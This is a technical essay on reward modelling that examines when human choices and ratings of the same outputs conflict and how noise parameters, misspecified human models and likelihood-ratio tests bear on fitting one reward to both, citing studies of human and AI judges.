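Suppose item A has a reward of 9 but is hard to judge, so its ratings have a noise level of 3. Item B has a reward of 8.5 and is easy to judge, with a noise level of 0.5. The scale stops at 10. About 37% of raters would give A more than 10 but have to enter 10. The scale rarely cuts off errors in the other direction, so A's average rating is only about 8.2. Almost no one would rate B above 10, so its average stays at 8.5. The worse item therefore gets the higher average, however many ratings the developer collects.

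Choices have no cap. If people compare the two items using the same noisy impressions, they choose A about 57% of the time, because the difference between the impressions has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 3. So the majority chooses A while the average ratings favour B, even though both depend on the same reward and nobody is biased.

In this example the median ratings are still 9 and 8.5, because the cap changes only the ratings above it. Only the averages reverse, but a joint model with normally distributed rating errors uses the averages. The reversal also requires a large difference in noise. If A's noise is 1.5, three times B's, A still has the higher average, at 8.8. The averages reverse only when A's noise reaches about 2.3.

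Questionnaire researchers have studied the same problem. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) reports a survey of three psychology journals, in which every article that mentioned Likert scales and analysed ordered grades treated the grades as measurements with equal steps. The paper shows that this can produce false findings, hide real ones, and reverse the order of two averages. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) summarises the reasons, first that the steps between grades need not be equal. *Ordinal Models*, a set of workshop notes, also lists unequal spreads of the underlying opinions, which cause the reversal in the example.

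Liddell and Kruschke warn that there is no sure way to detect these errors while treating grades as measurements. They recommend ordered-probit models, which assume a continuous opinion behind each grade and estimate the boundaries between grades. An ordered-probit model with one noise level for all items would still force A and B to have the same spread, so the capped example also needs a separate spread for each item. Some apparent conflicts between choices and ratings therefore come from noise that a single σ for all ratings can't represent.

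Developers can check this explanation by comparing ratings with choices across the scale. Hard-to-judge items near the top should get lower average ratings than choices imply, and those near the bottom should get higher ones. In the middle, the conflict should disappear because errors can go equally far in either direction.

Choices can mislead too when the noise is skewed. Suppose a person always rates B at 6. They rate A at 7 on 70% of occasions, but on the other 30% a flaw in A annoys them so much that they rate it 2. A's average is 5.5, half a point below B's. If the person goes by the same impressions when choosing, A wins 70 of 100 comparisons. These figures match the conflict between A and B above, again without any bias. Which item has the higher reward depends on whether the reward stands for the average impression or the typical one. This case would be detectable from the ratings,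 though, because A's ratings would cluster at 7 and 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.3, far from the σ = 1 that the other items implied.

Comparisons alone would reveal much less. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from a known result that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about how the noise is distributed. It adds that this also makes it impossible to test the form of the noise separately from the form of the preferences. The paper proposes recording how long people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when they see a large difference. In the example, the person would pick B rarely but quickly, which would suggest that B's advantage on those occasions is large. The paper proves that choices reveal preferences, whatever the distribution of the noise, if response times meet a simple condition, and that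 standard models in economics and psychology meet this condition.

### What a low fitted β can mean

If the modes conflict on many items, a joint model with a free β may fit a low value for choices. Suppose that in 100 pairs the ratings put one answer exactly a point ahead, and people choose that answer 65 times. The fitted β is ln(65/35) ≈ 0.62. At least three situations produce this number:

- People are careless. They pick the better answer 65% of the time in every pair.
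- People choose reliably but have a bias. They have a β of 3, but in a third of the pairs the lower-rated answer is longer, and they reliably pick the longer one.
- The reward model is too simple. People value something that makes them choose the lower-rated answer in a third of the pairs, but the model has no way to represent it.

More answers would help with carelessness, but the other two require a different model. Repeating the questions would distinguish carelessness from the other two, because a careless person gives the same answer twice about 55% of the time, while a person with a β of 3 in either direction does so about 90% of the time.

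Repeated judgments can't distinguish a bias from a reward model that is too simple, because both produce the same choices. The difference is whether people would endorse the preference. If they want longer answers, the developer should add length to the reward, but if length merely impresses them, the developer should remove its influence. A more flexible reward model doesn't settle this, because a neural network trained on choices alone can learn the preference for length as part of the reward. The fitted β then rises towards 3 whether or not people would endorse the preference.

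A conflict can also raise β. Suppose A and B from the earlier example were the only data, the scatter of ratings fixed σ at 1, and β were free. Setting β to 0 would let the model match the ratings exactly while giving each choice a probability of 50%, which lowers the log-likelihood by 8.2 compared with a perfect fit to both. The model can do better by making the gap slightly favour A, then shrinking it towards zero while raising β without limit, so that their product stays at 0.85. This matches the 70% rate at which people pick A, and the error in the ratings lowers the log-likelihood by only 6.25. The fitted β would therefore be extremely high even though people pick A only 70% of the time.

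*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to check whether a robot's set of possible rewards is missing something. A robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table, and its reward is a weighted sum of three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's height above the table, and the cup's distance from a laptop. The robot infers the weights and β together, with the length of the weight vector fixed at 1 so that values of β are comparable.

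They compared three demonstrations. After a computer-generated perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights with the highest β. After a person's imperfect demonstration of the same task, it still inferred the right weights, but with a somewhat lower β. The third demonstration was also perfect, but it aimed to keep the cup away from a person's body, which wasn't one of the features. The robot then spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights and gave the lowest values of β the most probability, so it treated this perfect demonstrator as more erratic than the imperfect one.

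If β is low for every possible set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for help, or ignore the input. As β approaches zero, the input no longer changes the robot's belief about the weights, so the robot doesn't learn something false from it. When a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, a method with a fixed β wrongly changed the weight on the table feature and made the arm oscillate. The method with a fitted β left that weight mostly unchanged, but it did not learn to keep the cup upright.

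For pushes, the researchers estimate β from wasted effort. They calculate the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the robot's features, and β is inversely proportional to how much the person's squared effort exceeds that of the smallest push. If the robot's features cover only the table, a sideways push counts as wasted effort, even if the person had a good reason for it. To learn which values of β indicate a missing feature, the researchers used pushes from people they had told what to aim for.

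Bobu and colleagues admit that the warning can fail. If the robot's features explain an input fairly well, the robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. A more flexible reward model makes this more likely, and they expect that only a larger and more varied set of inputs would expose the problem. Large neural reward models are very flexible, so a moderately high β is weak evidence that they represent what people care about. A joint model could also have a high β for choices and a low σ for ratings even though the two conflict on a minority of items.

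### How much a wrong model of people distorts the reward

A wrong error model can badly distort the learned reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards, once with the correct model of the bias and once with the usual noisy-rational model at β = 10. The wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases did, sometimes so much that keeping the initial guess about the reward would have been better. In one case, a shortsighted person took a path to a nearby reward because a better one lay too far ahead to notice. Under the noisy-rational model, the path was evidence that the distant reward wasn't much better.

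Setting β to 10 means assuming almost no mistakes, so this result is compatible with the gains Ghosal and colleagues found when they fitted β to biased behaviour.

A wrong assumption about which options a person considered can also reverse the learned reward. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because the shopper couldn't properly evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case they identify, the robot mistakes the best answer the person could give for the worst, and its estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward. Ratings can lead to the same error if raters grade an answer against alternatives that the model doesn't know about, such as the answers they saw just before.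 No value of σ can represent this effect, because the alternatives shift the grade in a definite direction.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model of people can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, it constructs a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose inferred reward is far from the true one. In the simplest example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person follows the model except when the true reward parameter is almost zero, when numbers in a tiny interval around the observed one become a billion times more likely. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but the observed number is now evidence that the parameter is near zero, which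 one would not infer using the assumed model.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody behaves like this, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed answers. They also prove a limit on the error for smoother behaviour. If the log-probability of each answer curves downwards by at least a constant c as the reward parameters change, the expected squared error of the inferred parameters is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person and the model. Under this condition, a more accurate model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

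They checked this on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human, then inferred the landing site using models of people that ranged from near-perfect play to the program itself. The error in the inferred site shrank as the model came closer to the program. This is encouraging for small, smooth biases, but the conflict between A and B is large and not confined to a few answers. If the ratings are right, the model predicts that people choose A 38% of the time, but they choose it 70% of the time.

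Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a harsher conclusion about learning a reward from demonstrated behaviour. They ask which mistakes in the model still produce a reward that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. For the noisy-rational model, a wrong β is harmless because it only multiplies the learned reward by a constant, and the true β may even depend on the reward. Every other mistake changes the ranking for some reward, as does any mistake in a model that assumes perfect behaviour.

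Their companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that many models of behaviour also fail if a parameter such as the discount rate is slightly wrong. Demonstrations can't reveal everything about a reward, and what they miss depends on the discount rate. For example, a loan of 9 now for 10 back at the next step is worth nothing to a person who discounts by 10% per step, so their behaviour can't show whether the reward includes a million such loans. If the true discount rate is 11%, each loan is worth 0.1, and a million of them could dominate the reward. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data identify a single reward, which largely explains their more optimistic result. The problem also doesn't arise when people judge a finished answer, because there are no later rewards to discount.

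The tolerance for a wrong β doesn't apply to a joint model, because the ratings fix the unit of reward and a wrong β then changes the balance between choices and ratings. In the conflict between A and B, raising β from 1 to 2 changed the winner.

Skalse and Abate also consider a weaker requirement, that the learned reward has the same best behaviour as the true one, even if it ranks the rest wrongly. The noisy-rational model meets it exactly when people take every available action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever other mistakes they make. This condition is much easier to satisfy, but at least one mode violates it if choices and ratings consistently disagree about the best item. For example, if people most often choose A but typically rate B highest, A and B cannot both be the single best item. Estimating each mode's noise level doesn't show which mode is wrong about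 the best item.

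## How far do people's choices and ratings of the same outputs agree?

If choices and ratings conflict in large samples, no values of β and σ can reconcile them. But most studies that collect both have few answers per item, so some of the disagreement they report is random error. To estimate how much, we need to know how often the same person answers differently when asked again.

### How much disagreement random error predicts

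Suppose a person who compares the same two answers twice picks the same one with probability a, and a person who rates both answers twice puts them in the same order with probability b. If one reward lies behind both modes and the errors are independent, a choice agrees with the order of the ratings with a probability of about

1/2 + 1/2·√((2a − 1)(2b − 1)).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the formula gives 74%. If a and b are equal, it gives that same value, so two equally reliable modes should agree with each other as often as each agrees with itself. Only agreement well below the formula's value suggests a systematic disagreement. A small shortfall is weak evidence of one, because some pairs may be hard to compare but easy to rate, which also lowers agreement.

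Few studies ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. When they had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. Switching to "about the same" counted as not repeating the preference. The sample was small, and because participants didn't rate single answers, the study measures how consistently people choose but not how consistently they rate.

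### Different people rating and comparing chatbot answers

The best-known comparison of ratings and choices for language models is by Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared the answers in each pair, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined three of their judgments. The researchers then checked whether the ratings put the two answers in the same order as the comparisons. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

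| | Comparisons tie | Comparisons favour answer 1 | Comparisons favour answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings favour answer 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings favour answer 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs, so they disagreed on about 60%, the figure in the paper's abstract. If the two had been unrelated but had the same totals, they would still have agreed on 33% of pairs.

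Most of the disagreement comes from ties, however. For 45% of the pairs, one mode had a tie and the other had a winner. The researchers say they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number when measuring agreement between raters. If they also did so here, as the many ties suggest, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would count as equal. The modes favoured opposite answers for only 14% of all pairs, or 34% of the pairs where both had a winner. By the formula above, random error alone would produce that 34% if each mode repeated its own verdict 66% of the time, which is between the two repeat rates for chatbot comparisons.

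Bansal and colleagues did not ask anyone the same question twice, so the actual repeat rates are unknown. As the closest substitute, they scored how well a fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side had a tie. The result was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table above is 63.1%, so the ratings matched the comparisons about as well as one more person's comparisons did. This isn't quite a fair test, because a panel of three should be steadier than one person, and two panels of three should therefore agree more often than 62.7%. Ratings and comparisons probably disagree somewhat more than two panels making the same kind of judgment would, but the data don't show how much.

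The ratings were also noisy. The fourth worker's rating differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points on average, which implies a σ of a little over 1 point, including differences between raters. The gap between two averages of three ratings then has a standard error of about 0.9. The average gap in ratings was 1.28 points in pairs where choices and ratings contradicted each other and 1.58 where they agreed. Contradictions were therefore more common for answers of similar quality, as expected from random error.

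The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate and compare the outputs in about 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42% of the pairs. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a language model's answers nearly the same every time, so random error between runs can explain little of the disagreement, and collecting more answers wouldn't remove it. Ties again account for most of the disagreement, but when neither method gave a tie, the two contradicted each other 38% of the time. GPT-4 did a little better on a smaller sample, where its ratings and comparisons agreed on 50% of pairs.

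### Signs that the two modes reward different things

Another experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence of a systematic difference. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each new question, and people judged these picks against a stronger model's answers. When people compared answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated answers instead, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared, with gains of 5 points from the model trained on ratings and 4.3 points from the model trained on comparisons.

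Random errors in the training labels could make one reward model worse than the other in both tests, but they can't explain why each model does relatively better when the test uses the mode it was trained on. The differences are small relative to the standard error, which is about 2 points for a win rate on 553 questions. But the pattern recurred when the researchers used a different type of reward model, and when they converted the ratings to comparisons before training. GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the judgments in those repetitions, so they are better evidence about GPT-3.5 than about people.

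Perhaps raters check an answer against the instructions, while people who compare two answers notice which is more interesting. In one task, Alpaca had to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. Two of the three workers who compared the results preferred answer 2, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". The raters gave answer 2 scores of 2, 1 and 2 because it broke the rules, and gave answer 1 scores of 4, 4 and 5. But a two-to-one majority is weak evidence. If 70% of people preferred answer 1, two or more of three workers would still pick answer 2 about 22% of the time. The abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring dense answers and choosers favouring accuracy, so the examples don't establish which group cares more about correctness.

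The researchers also asked for ratings of both answers side by side. The order of these ratings disagreed with that of the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as comparisons did. Both sets were ratings on the same scale, so some of the disagreement between comparisons and separate ratings may come from seeing one answer or two at a time, rather than from giving a number or a choice.

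### AI judges that answer many times

Developers often use language models in place of human judges, and a model can judge the same answers many times without remembering its earlier judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged two good answers to each of 29 questions. Each model compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons differed from the judge's majority choice for that pair. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which was larger than the average gap between the two answers' mean scores (0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini).

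Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose exaggerates differences that barely exist. If choosing meant scoring both answers afresh and taking the higher score, the better answer would win only 59% of the time at a score gap of 0.19 and 66% at 0.36. But the judges repeated their majority verdict about 86% of the time, so the comparisons contain information that the scores lack. The scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room to separate two good answers. A joint model could describe the mismatch with separate noise levels, setting β to very roughly 10 per point for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for GPT-4.1-mini. This works only if the majority verdict usually favours the answer with the higher mean score, and the main results don't show how often it does.

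One result does look like a systematic disagreement. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 72% of the questions, although its mean scores for A and B did not differ significantly. With 50 scores, the standard error of a mean is below 0.1, so random error is unlikely to hide a large preference. Yagubyan attributes the result to a bias for whichever answer comes first. But the paper also reports that the order was random, and A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the judge may have favoured its own style. Either way, the comparisons show a bias that doesn't clearly appear in the scores.

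*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested such biases by taking pairs of chatbot answers and rewriting the one an AI judge liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open models, the judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers, and in 9% when it scored them separately. The researchers calculated the verdicts from the models' probabilities instead of sampling answers, so random variation between runs had almost no effect on these rates. If the rewriting had only added the same amount to one reward shared by both modes, the judge should have switched about equally often in each.

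In another test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, the only thing the judges were supposed to assess. The judges gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but when asked to compare them, called a tie in only 2% to 7%. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that irrelevant style affects scores less than comparisons. But a judge that gives almost everything the same score would also pass this test.

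*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted AI judges' scores into comparisons, then checked these and the judges' direct comparisons against the same reference labels. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the two modes, partly because many models gave every answer the same score, which produced only ties. When models did vary their scores, scoring could be more accurate. In judging coherence, for example, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a κ of 0.353 with scores and 0.245 with comparisons, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Two modes with similar accuracy can still disagree with each other. If each is right on 70% of pairs, they could disagree on up to 60%.

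None of these studies shows that people disagree with themselves in the same way. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a language model's answers about single items and about pairs of offers fit a single utility measured in dollars. It notes that people are inconsistent too, so the useful question is whether the model departs from a single utility more than people do. Answering that would require asking people the same questions.

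### The same people rating and comparing

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings and choices from the same people. For each question, three to five annotators rated two answers on five-point scales, including one for helpfulness, then chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The correlation between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90.

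This is far closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but the study's design makes agreement more likely. An annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to choose the second. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair, then dropped the pairs where even these were far apart, about 10% of the total. Keeping the most similar preferences is enough to make annotators look more consistent, and the two steps together raised agreement between annotators from a κ of 0.49 to 0.84. The researchers did not ask anyone to repeat a judgment, so we can't compare the correlation of 0.90 with the highest that random error would allow.

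When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is consistent with a single reward, because on a five-point scale answers with rewards of 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3, but annotators can still tell them apart when comparing them directly. In 7.4% of the samples, annotators showed no overall preference even though the ratings differed by at least one point. Wang and colleagues think this is mostly because annotators disagreed and their preferences cancelled out.

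### Images and videos

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both by comparing items and by rating them on a five-point scale. Their comparisons matched the group's consensus more closely (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than their ratings did (0.71 to 0.87). Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. A separate offset for each rater would correct for the differences in average, but not for differences in how often raters use the ends of the scale.

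Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, compared people's ratings and choices for 60 compressed videos made from five scenes. Fifteen people rated each video from 0 to 100 next to the uncompressed original, and the researchers averaged these ratings. In other sessions, people chose between two versions of the same scene. The researchers converted these choices to the same kind of quality scale that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used, where a gap of one unit means that 75% of people prefer the higher-scoring video. The converted values correlated with the average ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the raw number of votes each video won.

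The relationship was nearly linear in every scene, but the slope differed between scenes. One unit of quality was worth 5.6 rating points in the market scene and 9.4 in the bistro scene. The researchers then added comparisons between different scenes at the same compression level, asking which video had better quality in terms of compression artifacts. The table shows the rating points per unit of quality before and after adding these comparisons.

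| Scene | Same-scene comparisons only | With comparisons between scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 5.63 | 6.45 |
| Balloon | 6.43 | 6.84 |
| Starting | 7.23 | 6.68 |
| Hurdles | 9.19 | 6.66 |
| Bistro | 9.42 | 8.43 |
| Correlation with ratings, all scenes | 0.925 | 0.979 |

Much of the difference between scenes therefore came from missing data, not from a conflict between ratings and choices. Without comparisons between scenes, the only fixed point in each scene is its uncompressed original, and errors accumulate with each step down in quality. A joint model fitted to the first set of comparisons would have treated these errors as rating noise or as disagreement between ratings and choices.

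The slope for the bistro scene was still about a quarter steeper than the average of the others. This could be a real difference in how people rate and compare that scene, or a remaining error. In the standard comparisons, people saw every pair twice with the sides swapped, but Zerman and colleagues don't report how often people chose the same video both times. Even with a correlation of 0.979 between averages, choices and ratings could put videos of similar quality in opposite orders, because the 60 videos range from nearly perfect to badly damaged and the large differences dominate the correlation.

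### Training one reward model on both labels

Reward-model builders often use both choices and ratings without testing whether they agree. Wang and colleagues first trained a model based on Llama 3.1 70B to predict helpfulness ratings, then trained it further on comparisons between answers. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The regular version uses only which answer won, the margin version requires a larger gap in reward when the preference is stronger, and the scaled version multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference.

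| Loss for comparisons | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The gain of 0.7 points equals about 20 tasks if each counts equally. Wang and colleagues attribute it to complementary information in the ratings and comparisons. In their procedure, the ratings determine only where the second stage of training starts, and nothing keeps the reward close to the ratings after that. The procedure is therefore not a joint model, and it has neither a β nor a σ to estimate.

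Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use a joint likelihood to rank language models from the verdicts of AI judges. Each model has one ability, which generates both its wins in comparisons and its scores. They raise the likelihood of the comparisons to the power ω and that of the scores to the power 1 − ω, and set ω to 0.5. The exponents are a loss weight, which implies a noise level, as explained earlier. At 0.5, the weighted likelihood is the square root of the ordinary joint likelihood, so the same abilities maximize both. The weighting affects the estimates only by doubling the strength of a penalty on large parameter values relative to the data. The weight of 0.5 is therefore a default, not a finding that comparisons and scores are equally reliable.

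The method also corrects for several biases, which it estimates from GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. For example, GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.411, enough to pick them over equally good rivals 60% of the time. Judges can also differ in how strictly they score, and the order of the answers can influence their comparisons. The corrections reversed the ranking of about 10% of model pairs. However, the method assumes that, apart from these biases, a model's scores and comparisons reflect a single ability, so the fit still compromises between them wherever they conflict for another reason. Katoch and colleagues list the single ability as a limitation, because models can be good at different tasks, and say that nobody has yet checked at scale whether the corrected abilities track what evaluators want to measure.

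### Why better accuracy doesn't show that the modes agree

Every RewardBench task is a choice between two answers, so ratings can raise the score only by helping to predict choices. They can do this even if ratings and choices conflict on some answers. Suppose the two agree on 94 of 100 pairs and consistently disagree on the other 6. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly would score 94% on a benchmark based on choices, slightly more than the best model in the table, and the score alone wouldn't reveal that its errors came from the conflict.

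Choices and ratings measure different things, and combining them can improve accuracy when their disagreement comes from opposite biases. If A is truly 0.3 better than B, but ratings are biased by 0.5 towards B and choices by 0.5 towards A, then ratings alone rank the pair wrongly. The average of the two is unbiased and ranks the pair correctly.

Accuracy also depends on who supplied the benchmark's labels. Wang and colleagues compared their final model with a leading competitor on difficult chat tasks. Their model was at most 2.2 points behind where people had chosen the better answer, but 11 to 19 points behind where GPT-4 had chosen it, probably because the competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgments.

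Which kind of reward model does better can depend on the benchmark. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on the same comparisons in two ways. One version was a Bradley-Terry reward model. The other wrote an assessment of each answer on its own and gave it a score, and was rewarded in training for scoring the preferred answer higher. On RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.9 and the other version 87.2. On RMBench, which has tasks at three levels of difficulty, the Bradley-Terry model scored 70.9, below both the other version's 80.3 and the 73.2 that Qwen3-14B scored before this training.

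## How can hidden disagreement be detected and modelled?

A higher benchmark score doesn't rule out a conflict between choices and ratings, so a developer has to look for one directly. The easiest checks reuse answers people have already given, while others require asking people again or training several reward models.

### Fitting each mode on its own

Before fitting a joint model, a developer can estimate the rewards from the choices alone and from the ratings alone, then compare the two. In the earlier example of A and B, 70 of 100 choices favour A, but the average rating favours B by 0.5. With β = σ = 1, the estimated reward of A minus that of B is 0.85 from the choices (standard error 0.22) and −0.50 from the ratings (standard error 0.14). These estimates differ by 1.35, with a standard error of √(0.22² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.26. The difference is more than five standard errors, which noise alone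 would produce less than once in a million tries.

With ten comparisons and ten ratings of each item in the same proportions, noise would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. A developer needs about 30 comparisons and 30 ratings of each item for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting the conflict, and over 500 of each if the modes differ by only 0.3.

The calculation also assumes β is known, although only β times the gap can be estimated from choices alone. But the gap has the same sign for any positive β, so a developer who doesn't know β can still test its direction. Here, the choices favour A by four standard errors and the ratings favour B by 3.5.

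With many items, the developer can plot the rewards from choices against those from ratings. If choices and ratings reflect the same reward, the points fall along a straight line with slope β, apart from random error. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 in 1,000 pairs will look like conflicts by chance. Points off the line are more informative if they have something in common, such as being unusually long answers.

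Fitting choices and ratings separately can also raise a false alarm. Xing constructs three items, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one version of the example, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Each majority prefers the item with the higher true reward, yet Bradley-Terry training on equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A. Under the logistic formula, the A-B and B-C rates imply that people choose A over C 92% of the time. They do so only 60% of the time, so the fit has to compromise. Accurate ratings would rank A above B, so the two fits would conflict even though no majority contradicts the ratings. The developer should therefore check the raw majorities too.

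### A likelihood-ratio test with free noise levels

Transport and marketing researchers have long combined surveys with records of what people did, and they developed a test for whether one set of preferences fits both. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, explain why comparing the estimates directly can mislead. In these models, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features plus a random term. The analyst can estimate only the product of each weight and a scale, which is smaller when the noise is larger. If survey answers are twice as noisy as real purchases, the estimated survey weights are half as large, even when people want the same things in both.

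Analysts can estimate the ratio of two datasets' scales, even though they can't separate the scale from the weights using either dataset alone. Hensher and colleagues credit this result to Ben-Akiva and Morikawa in 1990 and to Swait and Louviere in 1993. They insist that analysts rule out a difference in noise alone before concluding that preferences differ, whether the data are choices, ratings or rankings.

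For a reward model, the test has four steps:

1. Fit rewards to the choices alone and record the log-likelihood, L_c.
2. Fit rewards to the ratings alone and record L_r.
3. Fit one shared reward to both, with β, σ and the rating offset free, and record L_joint.
4. Compute 2(L_c + L_r − L_joint).

The statistic can't be negative, because the separate fits include the shared reward as a special case. If the shared model is right, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Bierlaire's *Likelihood ratio test* sets out the general case. The degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters in the separate fits. With K feature weights, the separate fits have 2K parameters and the shared model has K + 1 (the weights plus one scale), so there are K − 1 degrees of freedom. With a free reward for each of n items, there are n − 2. Two items are therefore too few to test the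 size of a disagreement when β is free, although they can still reveal a conflict in direction.

Suppose β = σ = 1 is known from other items. For A and B, the shared model fits a single reward gap to the choices and ratings together, while the separate fits estimate one gap from the choices and another from the ratings. The test statistic comparing the two approaches is 28.6. If the choices and ratings reflected the same gap, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

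In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada studied travellers on a Japanese route served by trains, buses and cars. They combined records of how 255 people had actually travelled with 434 survey answers from bus and car passengers about which mode they would prefer if, for example, the operator ran more high-grade trains. The model gives both datasets the same weights for travel time and cost, but each has its own constants for how much people like trains and buses. The survey's scale relative to real trips was 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so the two sources looked similarly noisy.

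Morikawa and colleagues don't report a likelihood-ratio test of the shared weights, but it can be calculated from their log-likelihoods, which are −149.25 for real trips, −271.18 for the survey and −427.59 for the joint model. The test statistic is 14.3, above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom (13 parameters in the separate models minus 10 in the joint one), and the p-value is about 0.003. (The log-likelihoods they print for models with no information differ by 1.0 between the joint and separate fits, but the statistic would still be about 12.3 after correcting for that.) Real trips implied that business travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, while the survey implied about 400. The joint model's estimate was 560, which neither source supports.

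All the survey answers came from bus and car passengers, so part of the difference may come from who was asked instead of how they were asked. Passengers also answered up to four survey questions each, and *Combining RP and SP data* notes that repeated answers from one person violate the independence that the usual joint estimation assumes. Four answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of four people, so the true p-value is probably higher.

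The chi-squared threshold doesn't apply to neural reward models because they have no clear number of free parameters, but simulation can replace it. Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, then generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the fitted model. Cycles made up 4.2% of the pattern in the real votes. In the artificial votes they made up 2.5% on average and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of sets. A developer could test a joint model by generating choices and ratings from the fitted model and repeating the test on each artificial dataset.

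Xing's example also shows that a misfit can be detectable without being important. The best single score lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, where a fair coin toss carries one bit of information. When Xing counted ties as half wins, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. With enough votes, a developer could reject almost any reward model, so the size of the misfit and the items that cause it matter more than the p-value.

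A rejection may also come from a poor formula for the ratings. *Analysis of Cardinal and Ordinal Assumptions in Conjoint Analysis* rejected the assumption that rating points are equally spaced, but reports that models with and without it gave the same underlying utilities. So a developer should repeat the test with estimated boundaries between grades before attributing the rejection to the raters.

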